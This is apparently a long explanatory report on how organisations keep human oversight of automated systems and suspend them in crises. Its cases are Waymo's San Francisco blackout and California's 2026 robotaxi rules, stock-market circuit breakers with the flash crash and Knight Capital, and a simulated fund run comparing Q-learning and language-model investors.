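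Reducing the number of requests is often better, because it doesn't require finding more people. Software can merge repeated requests from the same machine, or let an operator give one instruction to 30 cars stopped by the same closed road. The company can also run fewer cars when it expects a storm. Letting the machines solve more problems alone reduces requests too, but it removes human checks while conditions are abnormal.

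The overload also lasts longer than its cause. If requests fall to 60 a minute after the first half hour, the original 40 operators can handle only 20 old requests a minute alongside the new ones, so they need another hour to clear the backlog. Waymo's remote staff also faced a backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

### Green's critique and a reply

A policy can require human oversight even if people are unable to provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, partly because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to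 the human overseer as a safeguard. If something goes wrong, the overseer may be blamed instead of the people who chose the system.

The invented fleet shows how this could happen with a crisis rule. The company could satisfy a requirement for human fallback by naming its 40 operators, and a regulator might approve a larger fleet because of them. The arrangement would look sound on a normal day, but in a crisis the operators would fall behind within a minute. The requirement would have helped create that risk if it led the regulator to approve the larger fleet.

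Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply. It is partly a response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The paper accepts, citing Green, that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but it treats this as a problem that organisations can often solve through better design. It defines oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

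Their framework sets conditions that an organisation can check. To monitor an AI, people must get the relevant information in time and be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. The framework also spreads the work over different timescales. Front-line staff correct single outputs, engineers look for patterns over weeks or months, and compliance officers check that the organisation follows the rules.

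In air traffic control, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and suggest new routes. A controller may accept a suggestion, change it, reject it, or switch off the function and return to manual procedures. Supervisors watch the workload and can split a busy sector of airspace so that more controllers share the work. Aircraft can't stop in mid-air while a controller works out what has gone wrong, so many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

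This example answers part of Green's critique, because controllers have long training, clear authority and a separate backup. But these conditions are unusually favourable, and a benefits clerk asked to approve hundreds of algorithmic decisions a day may have none of them. Gaube and colleagues show that people can fill in the framework's template for real kinds of work. In a hiring example, filling it in showed that responsibility was unclear between two overseers. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether using the template reduced harm.

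They also concede that real-time oversight may be impossible where many AI agents interact, and suggest setting limits before deployment on what such systems can do. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has likewise doubted that a human can be in every loop. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should happen when nobody has shown that oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has evidence, whereas the framework helps an organisation find the weaknesses but leaves open who should stop it from going ahead.

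### Skill decay and manual drills

Staff who can take over from an AI when a company introduces it may later lose that ability. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI's introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workloads may explain part of the fall.

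Without regular practice, some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A drill that only has staff operate the controls may therefore miss the skills most likely to fade.

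Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. The best evidence on whether practice works also comes from pilots. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 of them on emergencies they had often rehearsed, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency took its familiar form, but more slowly and less consistently when it surprised them. Rehearsing the same scenario each year may mainly teach people to pass that exercise.

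Varied drills seem to work better than predictable ones. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots to handle control problems in a simulator. Half practised predictably, and the other half faced varied problems without warning. The second group coped better with a later surprise. The experiment was small and tested the pilots soon after training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it prevents accidents. Evidence on drills in which hospital or plant staff work without their AI is even weaker.

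Some proposals would require organisations to prove that they can manage without AI. One proposal would have chemical plants operate without it for 72 hours while keeping errors within agreed limits. The plant would also record how long staff take to gain safe manual control, how many errors they make and what share have taken part in a drill. The 72-hour figure is a judgement. A hospital might need to last longer after a cyberattack, while an air traffic centre may only need enough time to land the aircraft already in flight.

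*When Not to Automate* would apply a test earlier, when an organisation decides whether to automate a job. The test counts the lack of a manual fallback as a risk, and a high enough score for lost resilience or lost expertise means keeping the human role. The protocol also warns when automated tasks make up at least 80% of the working time in a process and no regulation requires a person in any of them.

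That exception is a weakness. In the protocol's example of a loan process with five tasks, automation reaches the 80% threshold, but the protocol drops the warning because regulation requires human involvement in underwriting. The underwriter may not know how to do the other four tasks if the software fails. Green's critique applies here because the protocol treats a legal requirement for human involvement as evidence that a person could take over. The protocol's designers also chose its thresholds without basing them on measured failures.

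An organisation would learn more from a direct test. The water plant could switch to manual dosing without warning on a day of low demand, with the AI ready to resume and a chemist checking every dose. It could repeat the drill at night and with the usual supervisor absent. To pass, staff would have to take over before harm occurred, which took 40 minutes in the earlier example. If they need 50 minutes, the plant could lower its suspension threshold so the handover starts sooner, or build a larger tank so dirty water takes longer to reach the town.

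## Suspending a fleet of driverless taxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals in the affected area went dark. Waymo's remote staff received more requests for help than they could answer promptly, and the company suspended its taxi service that evening. Waymo and the city later published figures, so this suspension is unusually well documented.

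### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in driverless cars. The company said the first traffic signals failed at about noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.

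At about 5 PM, requests for remote help rose far above normal. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged and almost six hours after the first traffic signals failed. It could have used the signal failures as an earlier trigger, but suspending at noon would have removed hours of service that the cars were providing without much difficulty. A graduated rule would have worked better, with Waymo keeping cars out of the dark area from noon and suspending the whole fleet only if requests rose.

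Suspending the service ended new rides but left the cars on the streets. A car driving back to its depot might have to cross more junctions with dark traffic lights and could request help at each one. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, the company had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

The city had advised residents to stay at home, which made the loss of the taxis less disruptive. The same suspension could do much more harm in an evacuation, when people without cars might depend on the taxis.

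### Stops, cars and retrievals

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" there. The Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably counted each stop as a separate car. The average was 1.9 stops per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others never.

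Waymo points out that the count of long stops includes those caused by congestion or erratic drivers, and that only a manual review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there were at most about 23 long stops for every 100 crossings. This average understates how bad the evening was, because the cars had coped well for the first few hours.

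Over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to fetch the car. This agrees with the city's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of the stops. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

However, the 96% includes any car that drove on by itself, no matter how long it had waited. The Commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and the true figure could be several times higher. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

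According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars obstructed fire crews at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A briefing for state legislators, the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), adds that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually demanded that Waymo's chief executive take the company's cars off the streets.

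Waymo's filing is much milder. The company wrote that it could not speculate about first responders' experience, and that it knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand. Both accounts can be true, because a car that blocks an ambulance and later drives on by itself counts among the 96%. The harm from a stop depends mainly on where the car is and who is behind it, so one car outside a fire station can do more harm than a hundred on quiet streets.

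### How a cautious check caused a jam

Waymo's cars can cross a junction on their own when its traffic lights are out, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe, and wait for the reply. The company introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was new. Staff usually reply promptly, so the check does little harm when one signal fails and one car sends a request.

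A blackout can produce requests for help faster than a fleet's staff can handle them. Suppose that each car in a fleet of 800 meets one dark traffic signal a day and asks for help one time in ten. Staff then receive 80 requests a day, or three or four an hour. If a blackout makes each car meet five dark signals an hour, and the cars still ask for help one time in ten, staff receive 400 requests an hour. Each car is as capable as it was the day before, but they all depend on the same team. Once requests arrive faster than the team can clear them, the backlog grows as it did in the queue example in the previous section.

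Stationary cars can also block one another, as Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* from photographs taken that evening. A blocked car cannot move even after staff answer its request, so staff may need to free certain cars first. This is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone, though he was speculating about the industry in general.

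Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the first responder hotline. The surge that had stopped the cars therefore delayed the emergency crews trying to get them moved.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a traffic lane has reached an acceptable minimal risk condition. Under the industry's definitions, a level 4 system can reach that condition without a person taking over, whereas a level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to drive. Smith argues that level 3 may be the more accurate label for a car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

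Crossing a junction without help was probably riskier than usual that evening because other drivers were confused. But each request for help made the other cars wait longer, so the cars should probably have asked less readily as the backlog grew, as in Wang and Rachev's model. Waymo's account doesn't indicate that they did.

### Waymo's changes and the case for outside rules

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, its representatives described a triage system for urgent problems and more training for the staff who answer the emergency line.

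The alert might have saved part of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, but it can't go off until requests are already rising. Marking a blackout region can prevent many of those requests. It also gives the cars more independence in a crisis, whereas most crisis rules reduce it. This is reasonable if the cars cross dark junctions safely without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but remote staff had confirmed some of them. It would be more useful to know how often staff told a car not to cross when it was about to, but Waymo's filing does not include that figure. If staff almost never did, the check was adding little safety.

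Outside experts wanted more than software changes. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Reuters that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews.

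Waymo disagreed, telling the Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules should address, because the company had already identified improvements. It also opposed a required response time for customer support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars become able to solve more problems on their own.

Waymo has a point about speed and flexibility. It had its alert working within six weeks, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles took 20 months to finalize its draft rules. A fixed ratio of staff to cars could also become outdated quickly.

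But Waymo's two main changes deal with dark traffic signals, and the next crisis may be different. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. An earthquake could block roads and disable the mobile network. The city can't judge how well Waymo would cope, because the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity.

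A regulator could require a result and let the company decide on staffing. For example, Waymo might have to show that its fleet can clear the routes to hospitals when half of its cars need help at the same time, and again when the network fails. It could pass with more staff, better software or fewer cars.

### Cruise and the lack of smaller steps

California had struggled to restrict a robotaxi fleet before. Until April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. In August 2023, the Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's briefing.

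The department persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet because it did not want to shut down the whole service. The reduction was a sensible middle step, since fewer cars would block fewer streets while the company looked for the cause, but the department needed Cruise's consent for it.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

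The department's other action against a company shows the opposite problem. In October 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after small rounding errors made its automated system shut down. Pony.AI lost its permit, although it corrected the code immediately and the recall covered only three vehicles. It regained the permit in late 2022, but only with a safety driver in the car. Requiring a safety driver might have been enough from the start.

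A regulator that can impose only a severe penalty may tolerate a fault for too long or punish a small one too heavily. Smaller steps can help with both problems, but the regulator needs reliable information to use them, as the dispute over Cruise's video shows.

### The rules of 2026

The California legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 in response to problems with driverless cars in San Francisco, including cars that had obstructed firefighters and driven into crime scenes. The law was set to take effect on 1 July 2026 to give companies time to comply (California State Assembly, 2024), so its duties did not yet apply on the night of the blackout, six months before that date.

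The Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026. The text of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets different dates for different parts:

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Remote staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Voice link in the car | An emergency official near the car can reach remote staff within 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
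| Emergency geofencing | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | 1 July 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police can report a traffic violation by a driverless car | 1 July 2026 |
| Operating restrictions | The department can limit fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or require a person in the car | 28 April 2026 |
| Immobilisation reports | The company reports each quarter on cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away | First full quarter after the rules took effect, July to September 2026 |

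The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, and the rule sets no deadline for the last car to leave. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it changed its wording to match AB 1777 after objections that the draft went further than the law.

Emergency officials also have to prepare before they can use geofencing. They must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the information they need. A fire department that waits until a blackout to notify the company may be too late.

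If the rules had applied in December 2025, the 53-minute hold would clearly have broken them. Geofencing could have kept more cars away from the substation fire. It would have been less useful for cars already stuck in a jam, because they could not have followed an order to leave. For those cars, the rules require remote staff to be able to move the car as an official directs or let the official move it.

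The 30-second limits cover calls from emergency officials but not requests from the cars, where the December backlog began. A company could meet the limits by moving staff from car requests to emergency calls. That would help a fire crew facing one blocked street, but it could leave more cars waiting elsewhere. A regulator should therefore check both response times in the same exercise.

The rules give some protection against a failed network. A company must monitor its driverless cars through a redundant communications network and describe what the cars will do if they lose the link. This description is weaker evidence of how the cars will behave than a test that cuts the link.

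The new reports would have left out most of the December stops. The department counts a vehicle as immobilised only if it stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve or drive it. A car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove on would not count. At most 63 of the 1,593 stops could meet the definition, and fewer once cars that had parked out of traffic are excluded.

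The reports are still an improvement, because the department had previously learned of such incidents only from news and social media. Companies must now state how long each immobilised car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. The Commission's two-minute count covers many of the missing stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for that data, with an exception for the blackout. The department could capture most of the missing stops by also counting any stop in a traffic lane that lasts longer than, say, five minutes, however it ends.

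Some legislators want to go further. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a bill that would add requirements for remote assistants, local incident technicians and emergency response. The state Senate passed the bill 27 to 9 before the committee considered it in July 2026.

### The freeway ban as a test of smaller steps

The department's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 shows how the power to restrict a fleet can work. The department found an "imminent hazard", which matches the new rules' test for an immediate restriction. A company may request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

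The ban applied to one type of road, so Waymo could continue on surface streets, where it was providing over half a million trips a week across its markets. Under the old rules, the department would have had to suspend the permit, negotiate a voluntary limit as it did with Cruise, or do nothing. Some passengers face longer trips under the ban, but Waymo can fall back on surface streets, which it already uses every day.

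Waymo had also tried to fix the same problem before the ban. After cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, the company paused its freeway rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's federal recall filing in June described more than a dozen such cases. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway service in late July, but its cars drove into construction zones again in November. This weakens the argument that a company's own corrections make outside rules unnecessary, although a construction zone is a different problem from a blackout.

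According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating envelope before the ban can be lifted. The DMV decides whether the evidence is good enough. By mid-November, it had announced no numerical standard or timetable.

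A numerical standard would show how much testing the decision needs. If a car wrongly enters one construction zone in 1,000, the chance that it passes n zones without an error is 0.999ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 zones, so a few hundred passes without an error would be weak evidence that the fault was fixed. Waymo can collect some of this evidence in its continuing freeway tests. Simulations could supply more if they include the kinds of closure that its cars misread in May and November.

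The department imposed the ban on 11 November, six days after the work-zone incursion. Six days may be fast enough for a recurring fault in the AI, particularly if the company stops the affected service sooner, but it is too slow for a blackout that jams a city within an hour. During such a blackout, emergency officials can now order cars away from particular areas, but the company will probably still decide whether to suspend the whole service. San Francisco therefore has a strong interest in agreeing with Waymo beforehand on a trigger for suspension, such as a set number of dark signals or a maximum wait for remote help.

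## Halting automated trading across a market

Stock exchange circuit breakers already have the kind of published trigger that San Francisco could agree on with Waymo. US exchanges adopted them after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and computer programs that sold automatically as prices dropped made the fall worse. A breaker halts trading by people as well as machines, without switching the machines off.

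### Three layers of halt

| Layer | Who acts | US trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's kill function | The trading firm or its broker | The firm's own limits, or a decision by its staff | That firm's orders |
| A pause in a single share | The exchange that lists the share | The price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | All US trading in that share, for at least five minutes |
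| A market-wide circuit breaker | All the exchanges, automatically | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All US share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's market-wide thresholds are 5,580 (a 7% fall), 5,220 (13%) and 4,800 (20%). A fall to either of the first two before 3:25 PM stops trading for 15 minutes, and each can do so only once a day. After 3:25 PM they have no effect, because the market closes at 4 PM. A fall to the third ends trading for the day at any time.

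The price band for a single share depends on the company's size and the share's price. Shares in the main large-company indexes that cost more than $3 have a band of 5% either side of their average price over the past five minutes. Most other shares above $3 have a band of 10%. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

US and European regulators approach a firm's own controls differently. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, focuses on orders that have not yet reached an exchange. A broker with direct access must have automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

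The European Union also requires checks before trading, but its 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading adds an explicit kill function. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel one program's orders without cancelling the rest. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still has to sell any shares a faulty program has already bought.

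### A pause and a reopening

If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $100 over the past five minutes, the band runs from $95 to $105.

1. Heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95. Nobody may trade below that.
2. A 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
3. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, and every other US exchange stops trading it too.
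4. Traders enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, while the exchange publishes the price at which those orders would match.
5. The exchange then holds an auction and picks the single price at which the most shares can change hands.
6. If that price is within a set range, trading reopens there with a new band. If not, the pause lasts another five minutes and the range widens.

The orders in the auction might look like this:

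| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| $94 | 35,000 | 60,000 | 35,000 |
| $92 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $90 | 65,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |

The auction price is $92. This is above the lower end of the range, $90.25, which is 5% below the edge of the old band, so trading can reopen with a new band of $87.40 to $96.60. If the orders had matched at $89, the exchange would have waited another five minutes and reduced the lower end of the range to $85.50. After a market-wide halt, the exchanges reopen each share with a similar auction.

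The five-minute pause helps even when the traders are machines that can decide much faster. In ordinary trading, a large seller can trade only with the buyers present at that instant. The auction collects orders from everyone who arrives during the pause, including people who need a few minutes to decide that $92 is cheap.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 PM, a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, so it would sell more as trading volume rose.

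High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then traded them with one another. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

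Shares had a second crisis at about the same time, and firms' own safeguards contributed to it. Many market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had set their systems to pause after an unusual price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Sell orders then matched with placeholder bids as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

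Suspending automation appears to have helped in one market and done harm in another on the same afternoon. The futures exchange paused all trading at once for five seconds and reopened with both buyers and sellers present. In the other market, market makers stopped separately while sellers could go on selling. The futures price might have recovered without the pause, so this one recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked. The harm from the separate stops is easier to trace, because the absurd prices came from orders that met no real bids.

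The market-wide breaker was not triggered. It was then based on the Dow, and at that hour only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. The S&P 500 fell about 8.6% below its previous close at its low, so trading would have halted under today's 7% threshold. The pauses in single shares were also introduced in response to this crash.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The failure at Knight Capital began inside the firm, where its own kill function should have been the first defence. According to the SEC's order against Knight (2013), the firm had written new code for a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the system's eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

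When the market opened, the eighth server read the signal the old way and kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its final loss was over $460 million, up from its first estimate of $440 million.

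Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither could stop an order. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but this was not connected to the system that sent the orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate that would have taken them past the limit in less than a second.

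Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function then started on those servers too. A kill function would have avoided this mistake because it cancels all orders without anyone having to find the fault first. The staff assumed that the earlier version was safe, and an untested fallback can fail for the same reason.

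The market's own halts were poorly suited to the fault at Knight because they respond to prices. Knight's trading helped move 75 of the 154 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those by more than 10%, but the other 79 moved less. The firm was losing millions of dollars a minute while the market looked fairly normal from outside. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

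### The magnet effect

A halt can hasten the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose that selling in a hurry costs a trader c, that being unable to sell during a halt would cost D, and that the trader puts the chance of a halt at h. Selling now is worthwhile if

hD > c, or equivalently h > c/D.

If c is 0.5% of the shares' value and D is 3%, the trader should sell once h, the chance of a halt, exceeds about 17%. Each such sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises h for everyone else. A longer halt makes this worse because it raises D. If D is 6%, the trader should sell once h exceeds about 8%.

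In the fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a breaker triggered by falling prices lowers the share price and makes it more volatile, so the market reaches the threshold more often than it would without a breaker. The result depends on how the model's investors trade, so it shows that this magnet effect is possible but not how large it is in a real market.

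Evidence from real trading is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used transaction data from Taiwan, where no share could move more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction. That difference fits the formula, because a trader may lose much less by waiting a few minutes for an auction than by waiting until the next day.

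China's market-wide breaker took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On that first day the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within about six minutes of the reopening. On 7 January it fell 5% soon after the market opened and reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening, so the whole session had less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

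The two thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so both h and D were high. The US thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second pauses trading for only 15 minutes. However, Chinese shares were already under pressure from weak economic news and a falling currency. They also fell sharply after the regulator withdrew the breaker, so the breaker was not the only cause of the selling. The speed of the second fall on both days is the best evidence that the rule added to the selling.

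### The US halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. Before that, it had halted trading only in October 1997, under older thresholds.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 AM | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 AM | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 AM | −12.0% |
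| 18 March | 12:56 PM | −5.2% |

All four halts came at the 7% threshold. The index never reached the next threshold, 13%, whereas the Chinese market had quickly fallen to its next one. But the halts did not reliably end the decline, since the index closed below the 7% level on three of the four days.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four days and reported in March 2021. It concluded that the breaker had worked as intended, that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, and that the thresholds and the 15-minute pause should stay. The group had detailed trading records, but its members ran the system they were judging. It also could not observe how the same days would have gone without a halt.

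These cases are a poor test of the magnet effect. The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, so traders had no time during the session to sell ahead of it. The halts on 9 and 12 March came within six minutes of the opening. On all three mornings, S&P 500 futures had already fallen overnight to their own limit of 5%. 18 March was the only day when the index approached the threshold over several hours of ordinary trading.

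A simple comparison of volatility before and after a halt would also mislead, because halts happen when prices are most volatile, and that volatility tends to subside whether or not trading stops. Pauses in single shares are much more common, so researchers can compare paused shares with similar ones that kept trading. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) did this with Nasdaq data and found that pauses helped traders settle on a new price, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

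Pauses in single shares can also interfere with one another when the whole market falls. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of other securities, so traders struggled to value a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading. Regulators and exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that every exchange waits for the listing exchange's auction, as in the example above.

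### Two kinds of AI in a simulated run

These halts dealt mostly with programs that followed fairly simple rules. AI traders that learn or reason may behave differently under stress, in ways that depend on how they work. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) summarised experiments with two kinds of AI investor in a European Central Bank bulletin, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. The details are in their working paper, *Ex Machina*.

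The experiments simulated a run on an investment fund. Fifty investors own one share each, and 30 of them can choose between redeeming the share now for a certain payment of 1 and staying invested. The fund sells assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each redemption hurts the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, staying pays

(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ measures the strength of the economy, and the researchers varied it from 0.4 to 1.

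When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.20 if nobody redeems, compared with 1 for redeeming, but only 0.79 if the other 29 all redeem. The right choice therefore depends on what the others do. When θ is below 0.5, everyone should redeem whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, everyone should stay. Between those values, economic theory allows either a full run or no run.

One group of investors used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to pay. The researchers trained this group for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The other group used DeepSeek's R1, a large language model that reasons in text before it answers. Each of its 30 investors received the same description of the game in a separate request.

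In the basic version, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language models were identical and had the same instructions, but in the middle range of θ some redeemed and others stayed because they made different predictions about what the rest would do.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, which left the average return unchanged. The language models behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning investors came to redeem at nearly every value of θ, even above 0.77, where staying was better whatever the other investors did.

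Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. After each round, the program updates its estimate of the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and the program correctly estimates the value of staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row would cut that estimate to 1.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then redeems and seldom tries staying again, so the low estimate has little chance of being corrected. Such a streak has a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts long enough for streaks like this to occur.

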